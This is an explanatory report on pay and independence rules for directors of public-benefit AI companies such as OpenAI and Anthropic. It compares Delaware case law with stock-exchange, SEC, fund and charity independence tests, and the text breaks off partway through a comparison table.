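# Pay and independence rules for directors of public-benefit AI companies

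## Mission-bound AI companies and the people who oversee them

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors have put very large sums into both companies. A few part-time overseers must hold each company to its purpose when that costs the investors money.

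One dispute about these overseers is whether they should be paid and, if so, in what form and by whom. Another is whether their eligibility should depend on a categorical test of independence or a case-by-case determination. Under a categorical test, a person does not count as independent if a listed fact applies to them, such as having received more than a set sum from the company. In a case-by-case determination, someone (usually the board itself) judges whether a person's ties could compromise their judgment.

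### Boards and their duties

A company's owners, its stockholders, ordinarily elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a sale of new stock, but it leaves the daily running of the business to managers. Some directors are managers themselves. Outside directors usually have careers elsewhere and learn about the company mainly from papers and presentations that its managers prepare.

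Every director owes a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires a director to gather the relevant information and consider it before deciding, so a director who approves a merger without reading the terms fails to meet it. The duty of loyalty requires a director to put the company's interests ahead of personal ones. A director who votes for the company to buy land from a firm that the director secretly owns breaches this duty, even if the other directors studied the price carefully. Courts seldom second-guess a business decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain. Directors with a personal interest in the outcome lose much of that protection.

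### How a public benefit corporation differs

Delaware law governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's public benefit corporations (PBCs). In an ordinary Delaware company, as the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders. They may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors of a PBC must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter.

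The statute assigns no weights to these interests, so two conscientious boards could balance them very differently and both comply with the law. The public has almost no way to enforce it. Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people stand to gain from the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. How an AI company balances these interests therefore depends largely on who sits on its board and who chose them.

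Under the Delaware Code, a director's legal protection also depends partly on whether the director has a personal interest in the decision. A director who strikes the balance meets the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, applied this provision in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student-loan PBC, had run short of cash. A special committee of its directors approved a rescue by two existing lenders that would raise the lenders' combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors should have pursued the highest value reasonably available, as directors selling control of an ordinary company must.

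The court held that this duty does not bind directors of a PBC. Greco and Guarnera report that it then dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee's members were disinterested and independent, and had challenged only its search for better offers, not its balancing of the other interests. The case involved a lender, and because of the concession the court did not need to explore what "disinterested" requires of a PBC director. The definition matters because directors who meet the standard have wide freedom to put a public purpose ahead of price, while those who fail it may have to defend the substance of their choice.

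A charity has no stockholders. It may earn money and own valuable assets, but it must devote them to its mission, and its directors have no investors' returns to balance against that mission. State attorneys general, rather than owners, police how it uses its property. A public benefit corporation (PBC) may pay its profits out to investors, and its directors would breach their duties by ignoring those investors entirely. The distinction matters at OpenAI, where a charity controls a PBC and the two boards share most of their members.

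### Who appoints OpenAI's directors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned within five days, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity.

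OpenAI's present arrangement, described in *Our structure*, dates from 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights, not from the size of the Foundation's holding. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the stock, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has scrutinized the restructuring, the Foundation alone can appoint directors but shares the right to remove them.

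The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company overlap almost entirely. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also direct the company. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, observe the company's board without a vote. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. In July 2026 the Foundation announced that the chief executives of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would join both boards. In September it added Christiano, a researcher who until 2021 led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

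*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the structure's first year, treats the overlap as a structural conflict of interest and gives little credit for Christiano's seat, which an agreement with California's attorney general required. OpenAI defends common membership as a way to avoid fragmented governance and advance the mission and commercial success together. This defense has some merit, since a charity whose directors never saw the company's plans would struggle to control it. But the overlap weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, because nine of the 11 people deciding would be judging their own conduct.

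The Foundation itself also has money at stake. OpenAI valued the Foundation's holding at about $130 billion at the closing, and the Foundation will receive more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A Foundation director with no personal investment may still see a higher share price as more money for charitable work.

### Who appoints Anthropic's directors

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, protects its purpose mainly through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors but does not run the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company calls them financially disinterested, meaning they have no stake whose value depends on Anthropic's performance.

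The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, and the number was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. The Trust now elects four of seven directors through a single Class T share, which gives it no claim on profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, so it would have to act through the directors it had chosen, or replace them.

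On other matters the founders have the decisive vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files before selling stock to the public, describes a Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Those matters include the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. A company called Founder LLC holds the share, and each founder who remains active has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

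The Trust's majority is less secure than its number of seats suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, listed one of the Trust's four seats as vacant in early October 2026. That left three Trust appointees and three other directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if employees side with them.

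Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Because a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some of the exchange's board independence requirements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations.

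Anthropic had warned prospective investors that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of the stock, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Since the listing, investors who object to such a decision can go to court far more easily. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so a 2% holding would cost about $22 billion. The alternative threshold, which applies only to listed companies, is $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at that price. Directors' stock also now has a public price, which can move within minutes of a board's announcement. OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued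 at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### Why pay and independence are one problem

Suppose a director of such a company must vote on whether to delay a new model by six months. The model would earn billions of dollars, but the safety staff want time to investigate behavior they found in testing and cannot explain. AI companies already face decisions like this. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused internal training, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

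If the director holds $4 million of the company's stock and a delay would cut the share price by a tenth, voting for the delay costs her $400,000. She may vote for it anyway, and having money at risk may even improve her judgment, since a disaster after release could cost her far more. If she receives a fixed yearly fee (a retainer) and no stock, she loses nothing when the price falls. But if she depends on the fee, she has a reason to please whoever can end her appointment. If she serves unpaid, neither pressure applies, but she may have had less time to study the test results, and she may earn her living at a firm that is waiting to use the model.

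Pay is thus itself a tie to the company, and any test of independence has to account for it. If any payment disqualified a director, only volunteers would be eligible, but a test that ignored pay would pass a director whose personal fortune depended on the vote. Whoever writes the test must therefore decide how much money is acceptable, whether to treat stock differently from cash, and whether to treat board fees differently from consulting fees. Under the Delaware Code, owning stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest in balancing profit and purpose, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. Anthropic applies a stricter standard to its trustees, who may have no financial stake in the company.

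Eligibility rules also affect how much pay matters to directors. A rule that excludes anyone with business ties to the AI industry removes many of the people who could most easily afford to serve unpaid, such as executives and investors. A larger share of the remaining candidates are academics, former officials and nonprofit researchers, who might need a substantial fee to take the seat and might come to rely on it for a large part of their income.

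## What a director is supposed to be independent of

A director can be free of one influence and subject to another, so a test of independence has to specify which influence it should keep out. In *Beam v. Stewart*, a Delaware Supreme Court ruling, Chief Justice Veasey (2004) reduced the inquiry to two questions: "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" A director may owe nothing to the chief executive but depend on an investor for her income. She may be able to judge a merger fairly but not an accusation against an old friend.

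A director is independent of a particular person or organization, for a particular decision, if she has no tie to them that gives her a substantial reason to decide on grounds other than the company's proper interests. The tie need not involve money. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), Vice Chancellor Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that any substantial reason can compromise a director's independence, including friendship or loyalty to an institution.

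A director can have no interest in a particular decision and still not be independent, though people often confuse the two ideas. She has an interest if she personally stands to gain or lose, as when the company buys land from her own firm. If the land belongs to her brother, she may have no money in the deal, but she is hardly independent of the seller. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) distinguishes the two ideas, but the Delaware Code combines them by requiring a "disinterested director" to have neither a material interest in a transaction nor a material relationship with someone who has one.

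Another kind of independence is having no financial stake at all, which Anthropic requires of its trustees. But a person who owns no shares can still be beholden to someone who owns millions. Commitment to the mission is a separate matter because it concerns what a director wants, not her ties to other people. A director who cares deeply about safe AI may still be unable to vote against a friend, and one with no ties to anyone may care only about the share price.

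### Who could sway a director

Management has the most regular contact with directors, and it may influence who keeps a seat. A director who hopes for consulting work, or who likes the chief executive, may accept a poorly supported assurance that a model is safe. The problem is clearer for directors who are themselves managers. In *Beam*, the trial court doubted that the company's president, given her position and substantial pay, could fairly consider a lawsuit against its chief executive. The defendants did not contest the point on appeal.

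Investors often have their own people on the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms insist on board seats to reduce the risk of backing a startup. Through those seats they can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, the budget and the sale of the company. A fund partner who serves as a director also answers to the fund, which may want its money back sooner than the mission allows.

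Customers and suppliers have narrower aims. A director who runs a software firm waiting for a new model gains from an early release. One who works for a chip maker gains when the company trains larger models, even if doing so is unwise. A director with shares in a competitor, by contrast, might vote for a delay and describe it as caution. An independence test that covered only pressure to move fast would miss this conflict.

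A director can be influenced by her employer's funders. Strine's opinion cites earlier Delaware rulings on university presidents. One president had solicited a $25 million gift from a company's chief executive, and the court held that the president was not independent of the donor because he might feel indebted to him. A court reached the same result for another president, whose university had received a $10 million pledge from a chief executive. But a court found no reasonable doubt about the independence of a third, whose university had received over $1 million from Disney's chief executive.

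Governments can offer contracts, appointments and access to secrets. A former official who hopes to return to office may hesitate to refuse a request from the people who could appoint her. Independence from government matters even for a company with a public mission, because a government answers to one country and OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

Ties to family and friends may influence a director more than any others, even when they offer nothing of commercial value. Strine gave the example of two wealthy brothers on the same board, neither dependent on the other, and thought no sensible person would say that one could investigate the other. He admitted that Delaware's courts have been inconsistent about more distant relatives. They have held that a brother-in-law and a grandson could not impartially judge a claim against their relative, but that a cousin could.

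### When the stockholders' shared interest is the problem

In an ordinary company, a director who owns stock gains when the other stockholders gain, which is usually considered healthy. The danger is that someone will take value from the stockholders, most likely a manager or controlling owner. The Delaware Code's rules on conflicts therefore focus on deals with directors, officers and controlling stockholders. They do not count a benefit as a material interest if it would go to the company or to "the stockholders generally."

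That exclusion leaves a gap at a mission-bound company. If an early release would raise the share price, a director who owns stock would gain from it, but the statute does not count her gain as a material interest because every other stockholder gains in proportion. It also would not count a close tie to a large investor who gains in the same way. The law may therefore treat a director as disinterested in the decision where her financial interest conflicts most with the mission.

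A PBC's board can legitimately weigh the stockholders' interests. But a director who has to balance those interests against other claims is in an awkward position if she owns a lot of the company's stock, much like an executor who is also an heir.

There was more reason to worry about financial pressure on the board under OpenAI's earlier structure. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes agreements under which the nonprofit's mission came before profit and investors were to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation." Investors' wish for a return was therefore an outside pressure on the board rather than an interest it had to balance. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 were independent and had no interest in the for-profit entities. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to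 leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter making this threat might have meant more if the employees who signed it had not stood to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion.

The law's concern with controlling owners also fits Anthropic imperfectly. The Delaware Code treats a holder as a controlling stockholder if it has most of the votes or the right to choose most of the board. Founder LLC, with 50.1% of the general vote, appears to meet the first test, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may meet the second. But the Trust exists to protect the mission, so control alone is a poor guide to which way a director will feel pressure. Under the Code, even if an interested person nominated or elected a director, that is not, of itself, evidence that she lacks independence.

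### Oracle, Beam and the burden of proof

Delaware judges decide whether a director is independent by looking at all the facts about the person and the decision. Many of the leading cases are derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, often against its directors. The claim belongs to the company, so the stockholder must normally first ask the board to bring it. A court excuses this step if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Such a board may let a special litigation committee of independent directors decide whether to pursue the claim.

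In 2002, the software company Oracle formed a committee to investigate stockholders' claims that four directors had sold stock in January 2001 while knowing that the company would miss its forecast. The chief executive, Larry Ellison, had sold more than $894 million worth. After Oracle announced the shortfall on 1 March, its share price fell 21% in a day. The committee's two members, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, had joined the board after these events. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee's 1,110-page report recommended that Oracle drop the claims.

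Both committee members were Stanford professors, as was Michael Boskin, one of the accused, who had once taught Grundfest. Another of the accused, Donald Lucas, had given the university $4.1 million and chaired a family foundation that had given it $11.7 million more. He had also given the law school $50,000 of stock after Grundfest gave a speech at his request. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged Stanford nearly $10 million, and he had discussed a $170 million scholarship program with the university. The committee's report left out most of this, and the plaintiffs uncovered it through discovery, the court-ordered exchange of evidence.

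The committee argued that a director lacks independence only if an interested person dominates and controls him. Both professors had tenure, neither raised money for Stanford, and none of the accused could cost them their jobs. Strine accepted these facts but still ruled against the committee. He reasoned that people act from love, friendship and collegiality as well as greed, and that any professor who cared about the university would find it hard to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of a crime. He did not find that either man had acted in bad faith, or even that the ties would make them lenient. Grundfest might have been tougher on his old teacher to avoid looking partial, but the connections would still have been on his mind.

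*Beam* reached the opposite result less than a year later. Monica Beam, a stockholder in Martha Stewart's media company, accused Stewart of harming the company by illegally selling shares in another company, ImClone. Stewart chaired the board, ran the company and controlled over 94% of the votes. Of the six directors, Stewart and the president could not judge the claim impartially, so Beam needed to raise reasonable doubt about the independence of only one more.

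The plaintiff pointed to Stewart's friendships with two directors, Darla Moore and Naomi Seligman. Moore had attended a wedding reception where Stewart was also a guest, and a magazine had described their close friendship. Seligman had contacted a publisher, allegedly at Stewart's request, about an unflattering biography. The trial judge called Moore's case close, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It also reasoned that Seligman's contact with the publisher could benefit the company as much as Stewart, since the company's brand depended on her reputation. The court held that a plaintiff must show a tie so strong that the director would rather risk her own reputation than the relationship. The friendships did not meet that standard, even when combined with Stewart's voting power.

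The two opinions rest on somewhat different views of directors. Veasey thought that people with reputations to lose would rarely sacrifice them for a social acquaintance. Strine refused to assume that directors are unusually willing to risk social disapproval. Both judges cited the legal scholar Lynn Stout, who argues that directors act from more than self-interest. Veasey used her work to support trusting a director's sense of honor, and Strine used it to support taking non-financial ties seriously. Her premise is sound, but it doesn't show how far to trust a particular director.

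The procedural difference probably mattered more, and Veasey said it might decide such cases by itself. In *Beam*, the court presumed the directors were independent, and the plaintiff had to overcome that presumption with specific facts before she could obtain discovery. In *Oracle*, the committee had to prove its independence, and the plaintiffs had discovery to test it. The facts also differed. The Stanford ties in *Oracle* were numerous and well documented, while Beam had little evidence and, as Veasey pointed out, had not even used her right to inspect the company's records.

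*Beam* held only that the plaintiff had not given enough reason to doubt that Stewart's friends were independent of her, and did not establish that they were independent. A body that nominates overseers for a mission-bound company can ask for more. It can require candidates to show that they are independent, as the Oracle committee had to, and it can investigate them before appointment instead of after a scandal.

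Later decisions and statutes have made the test for independence stricter in some respects and looser in others. In *Sanchez*, a 2015 case, the Delaware Supreme Court found that a 50-year friendship, together with significant business relationships, was enough to doubt a director's independence at the start of a suit (Deckelbaum, Hamill and colleagues, *Delaware Court Refinement of Director Independence Analysis*, 2015). The court weighed the ties together and contrasted this friendship with the thin social ties in *Beam* (Troutman, *Boards Should Be Mindful of Relationships in Assessing Director Independence*).

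In 2025 Delaware's legislature amended its corporate law to make it harder to challenge a director's independence. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's criteria for independence, the law now presumes that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026. In June the Court of Chancery applied the presumption in *Ayers v. Foley* and found that bare allegations about directors' pay, shared board seats, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams did not overcome it, according to *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (Harvard Law School Forum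 on Corporate Governance).

Anthropic's directors can benefit from this presumption now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, but OpenAI's cannot because it is not listed. The exchange criteria behind the presumption cover ties to the company and, where relevant, to a controlling owner. In 2003, Strine described such criteria as blanket labels applied regardless of the decision at issue. He conceded that judging each situation on its facts makes the outcome less predictable, but thought the closer fit justified this.

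### Is commitment to the mission a bias?

An investor might call a director biased if she joined an AI company's board because she fears what AI could do. Strine's opinion touches on this issue in passing. He lists a "guiding creed or set of moral values" among the motives people have besides money, and he warns that investigators can be too zealous, but he does not treat conviction as disqualifying.

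A director's conviction about the company's own purpose should not count against her independence. The legal test is whether something outside the company's interests is driving the decision, and at a PBC those interests include the public benefit. A director indifferent to the mission is no more neutral than one who believes in it, because she is likely to fall back on the share price, which is easier to measure. A believer who gave no weight to stockholders would breach her duty to balance, but the breach would not show that someone else had influence over her.

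A director is also supposed to be free of prejudgment. Strine discusses a special litigation committee at the health-care company HealthSouth. The committee's chairman announced in a press release that the chief executive had done nothing wrong, before the committee had investigated. By the same standard, a director is unfit to vote on releasing the next model if, before seeing any test results, they have decided that it must never be released, or that it must come out before competitors' models because only this company can be trusted with the technology. This is true even if the director sincerely believes in safe AI.

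The events at OpenAI in 2023 illustrate that people can appeal to the same mission and still disagree about how to serve it. Fan and Nguyen recount that the employees' letter accused the board of undermining the mission. Aprill and colleagues interpret the directors' actions as an attempt to preserve their ability to protect it. Many of those employees also had money at stake, so we cannot tell from the letter what belief alone would have led them to do.

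### Three invented directors

Suppose a safety researcher joins the board. She runs an institute that gets 40% of its budget from a large investor in the company, and the grant comes up for renewal next year. She owes management nothing, so she is independent of it, but it is hard to call her independent of the investor. Her position resembles that of the university presidents who solicited large gifts, and is weaker than that of the tenured professors in *Oracle*.

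The legal effect of the director's grant depends on the vote. If the company were buying computing power from the investor, the investor would have an interest of its own, and the grant could count against her. If the board were voting on an early release, the investor would gain only as other stockholders did, and the grant would not matter under the statute. Yet the release vote is more worrying for the mission. Her colleagues in AI safety might think less of her for approving the release, which would push her the other way, but she would not be impartial just because she faced pressure from both sides.

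A director can have no financial or personal ties to a company and still depend on its managers to tell him what is going on. Suppose a retired food company executive joins the board. He owns no AI stock, knows nobody at the company and has enough savings to give up the seat without regret. But he knows nothing about AI, so when managers tell him that a worrying test result is harmless, he cannot tell whether they have left something out. In practice he may follow management as closely as a friend of the chief executive would.

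A retired executive who is free to disagree with management but has little basis for doing so lacks competence, and most tests of independence would not detect this. Delaware law recognizes part of the problem. Veasey cites a merger case in which two members of a three-person committee paid so little attention that the third was in effect acting alone, and the court held that the committee had not functioned independently. Diligence and technical advisers whom management did not choose would help the retired executive.

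The last director has believed for years that advanced AI must be developed safely, and she has been close to the chief executive since they were students. Her belief does not compromise her independence, and she has no ties to investors, suppliers or rivals. Whether she is independent of the chief executive depends on what the board is deciding. She can probably judge a charitable grant in which he has no stake. She would find it harder to refuse a release he has championed, and harder still to vote to dismiss or sue him. Strine similarly observed that it is easier to refuse a friend's proposal than to take the friend to court.

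A judge applying *Beam* might well let the director take part in all of these votes if a plaintiff could show only a close friendship. Evidence of decades of shared holidays and business ventures would bring her case nearer to *Sanchez*. Her devotion to the mission would not remove the doubt about her independence, because she may sincerely believe that the mission depends on keeping her friend in charge.

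## How fixed independence tests work in existing law

The judges in *Oracle* and *Beam* examined particular friendships and donations after a dispute began. A stock exchange with thousands of listed companies cannot study every director that closely, so it uses categorical tests based on easily checked facts, such as who employed a director and how much the company paid her. Federal regulators, the tax authorities and the state of California apply similar tests to audit committees, investment funds and charities. The people who drafted these rules mostly wanted to stop managers from exploiting investors, or insiders from exploiting a charity. They were not thinking of a company whose public mission may conflict with its stockholders' returns.

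### The stock exchanges' tests

Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) both normally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and both combine a judgment by the board with a list of fixed tests. Nasdaq's Rule 5605(a)(2) excludes anyone with a relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with her independent judgment. Section 303A.02 of the NYSE's manual for listed companies requires the board to find that a director has no material relationship with the company. The fixed tests exclude some people regardless of the board's opinion, but a director who passes them all counts as independent only if the board finds that she is.

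Under both sets of rules, a director is not independent if the company has employed her in the past three years, or if a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time. A relative's more junior job does not disqualify her. Close relatives are her spouse, parents, children and siblings, the corresponding in-laws, and anyone who shares her home except domestic staff. The list leaves out friends, former colleagues and cousins. The 50-year friendship that troubled the court in *Sanchez* would not by itself have disqualified anyone under these tests, though a board could have considered it in its own judgment.

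Under other tests, a director is not independent if they are a current partner of the firm that audits the company's accounts. A director who is an executive officer of another company is also not independent if one of the company's own executives has served on that other company's compensation committee within the past three years, because the director and the executive could then help set each other's pay.

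A director also fails if she or a close relative has received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions. Jim Hamilton's blog (2008) explains that NYSE raised this figure from $100,000 to match the amount above which companies must disclose transactions with their insiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had raised that disclosure threshold from $60,000 in 2006. Nasdaq proposed the same increase as NYSE in June 2008, and the SEC (2008) received no comments on it. Matching the two figures makes compliance easier to check, but the limit isn't based on how much money it takes to sway a director. The test could pass an academic who earned most of her income from a $110,000 consulting fee, but it would disqualify a billionaire who received $130,000.

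Neither exchange treats stock ownership alone as disqualifying. NYSE explains in its commentary that even a significant holding does not prevent a director from being independent, "as the concern is independence from management." This reasoning is less reassuring at a company whose overseers may also need to resist the stockholders' shared interest.

### One customer, two results

Nasdaq and NYSE differ most over directors whose firms do business with the company. Nasdaq's test applies if the director or a close relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the other firm. The director fails if payments in either direction, in the current year or any of the past three fiscal years, exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue for that year or $200,000, whichever is more. NYSE's test applies if the director is an employee of the other firm at any level, or if a close relative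 is one of its executive officers. The director fails if payments in any of the last three fiscal years exceed 2% of the other firm's revenue or $1 million, whichever is more.

Suppose a director runs a software firm with $150 million in annual revenue, and the firm buys $5 million of AI services a year from the company on whose board she sits. Under NYSE rules, the limit here is 2 percent of her firm's revenue, or $3 million. The purchases exceed that limit, so she is not independent.

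Nasdaq measures the purchase against the revenue of the recipient, here the AI company. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Five percent of that is about $1.66 billion, more than 300 times what the director's firm spends, so she passes. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's $16.96 billion, the limit for the full year will be about $2.5 billion.

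Nasdaq's test can also be the stricter of the two. If the director instead ran a research firm with $8 million in revenue, and the company paid it $600,000 a year, her firm would be the recipient. She would fail Nasdaq's test, where the limit would be $400,000, but pass the NYSE's, where it would be $1 million.

NYSE's percentage roughly measures how much the relationship matters to the director's firm, and so how much she might fear losing it. Nasdaq's does the same when the AI company is paying her firm. When her firm is the customer, Nasdaq's percentage instead measures how much the AI company depends on her firm, which is rarely a concern with a director who is supposed to challenge its managers.

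Even NYSE's figure is an imperfect guide to influence. The software firm would pay the same $5 million, about 3% of its revenue, whether it could switch to another supplier within a week or had built its only product on the company's model and would be ruined by losing early access to the next version.

Nasdaq's customer test weakens as the company grows. At an AI company with less than $100 million in revenue, the software firm's purchase would have exceeded the limit. At Anthropic's present size, the test would exclude a customer's chief executive only if the customer spent well over $1 billion a year, which few firms could do.

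An executive of a large supplier can pass these tests because the payment limits rise with the supplier's revenue. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has signed up to buy or lease roughly $895.4 billion worth of goods and services, almost entirely computing and infrastructure, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within 12 months. If a chip maker had $300 billion in annual revenue, its executive could pass Nasdaq's test with sales to Anthropic of up to $15 billion a year, and NYSE's with sales of up to $6 billion. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Alphabet, also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private placement alongside the public offering. Nasdaq does not count payments that arise solely from investments in the company's securities. A supplier's executive could therefore have a strong interest in how fast Anthropic expands and still pass every fixed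 test. The board could find that she was not independent, but it would have to rely on its own judgment.

NYSE's look-back period covers past payments only if they involve the director's current employer. If she resigns as the software firm's chief executive the day before she joins the board, NYSE's payment test no longer excludes her, even if she keeps her shares in the firm. Nasdaq's test would still apply if those shares gave her control.

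The exchanges treat gifts to nonprofits differently too. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* points out that Nasdaq's test covers nonprofits as well as businesses. NYSE exempts charitable contributions from its payment test. But if an independent director is an executive officer of the charity, the company must disclose gifts above $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater. Suppose an AI company gave $500,000 to a safety institute with $4 million in revenue, and the institute's head sat on the company's board. She would fail Nasdaq's test, but under NYSE's rules the company would not even have to disclose the gift. If the money came from a large investor in the company instead, neither payment test would apply, because both cover only dealings with the company and its corporate group.

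### Audit committees, investment funds and charities

A listed company's audit committee supervises its financial reporting and its outside auditor. The SEC's Rule 10A-3, which binds companies on both exchanges, bars the committee's members from accepting any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, however small. They may still accept fees for serving on the board and its committees. The rule also covers money that reaches a member through her spouse, a minor child, a child living at home, or a law firm, bank or consultancy in which she is a partner or executive. It has no look-back period, so a consulting contract that ended last month does not violate it, though the exchange's three-year tests still apply.

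Audit committee members must also not be affiliates of the company, which broadly means they must not control it. Under a safe harbor, anyone who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting stock automatically meets this requirement. At Anthropic's offering price, a holding within that limit could be worth tens of billions of dollars.

US law on investment funds is stricter about ownership. A mutual fund pools its investors' money and usually hires an outside firm, the adviser, to manage it for a fee. A higher fee benefits the adviser's owners at the expense of the fund's investors, so the fund's independent directors must review the contract regularly. The Investment Company Act of 1940 limits "interested persons" to 60% of a fund's board. A director who knowingly owns even one share in the adviser, or in a company that controls it, is an interested person.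 A director does not become one by owning shares in the fund or by serving on its board, which is ordinarily a paid position.

This approach treats a stake that the director shares with the people she protects differently from a stake in the business she is supposed to restrain. Anthropic's rule barring trustees from having a financial stake in the company follows similar logic, but the exchanges' tests do not.

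The law on funds also lets the SEC declare a director an interested person if she has recently had a material business or professional relationship with the fund, its adviser or certain of their executives. Under the exchanges' rules, the company's own board decides whether such a relationship matters.

Larger US charities must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year and report how many voting members of their boards are independent. Under the form's instructions, a member is not independent if the charity or a related organization paid her as an officer or employee, or paid her more than $10,000 as a contractor, during the tax year. She is also not independent if she or a family member had business dealings with either organization that were large enough to report. Donations of any size to the charity do not affect her independence. The instructions govern only disclosure,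 so they do not prevent anyone from serving.

The reference to related organizations matters for the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group. If the company counts as related, a Foundation director who receives a salary from it is not independent, even if the Foundation pays him nothing. The instructions exempt reasonable fees for serving on the charity's board. They are less clear about fees for serving on a related company's board, and nine people sit on both OpenAI boards.

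Section 5227 of California's Corporations Code limits paid insiders on the boards of nonprofit public benefit corporations, the usual legal form for a California charity. Despite the name, these are unrelated to PBCs. No more than 49% of the directors may be people the charity is paying for services provided within the past 12 months, or relatives of those people. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count. The limit would allow five such directors on an 11-member board. The OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors but is a Delaware corporation, so the section does not bind it directly. The section also mentions only payment by the charity itself, so employees of a company the charity controls might not count toward the limit.

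The six tests differ considerably in the payments, periods and relatives they cover:

| Test | Payments or stakes that count | Look-back period | Relatives covered | Fees for board service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2) | Over $120,000 in pay; business payments over 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000 | Three years | Spouse, parents, children, siblings, in-laws, household | Exempt |
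| NYSE Section 303A.02 | Over $120,000 in pay; business payments over 2% of the other firm's revenue or $1 million | Three years | Same as Nasdaq | Exempt |
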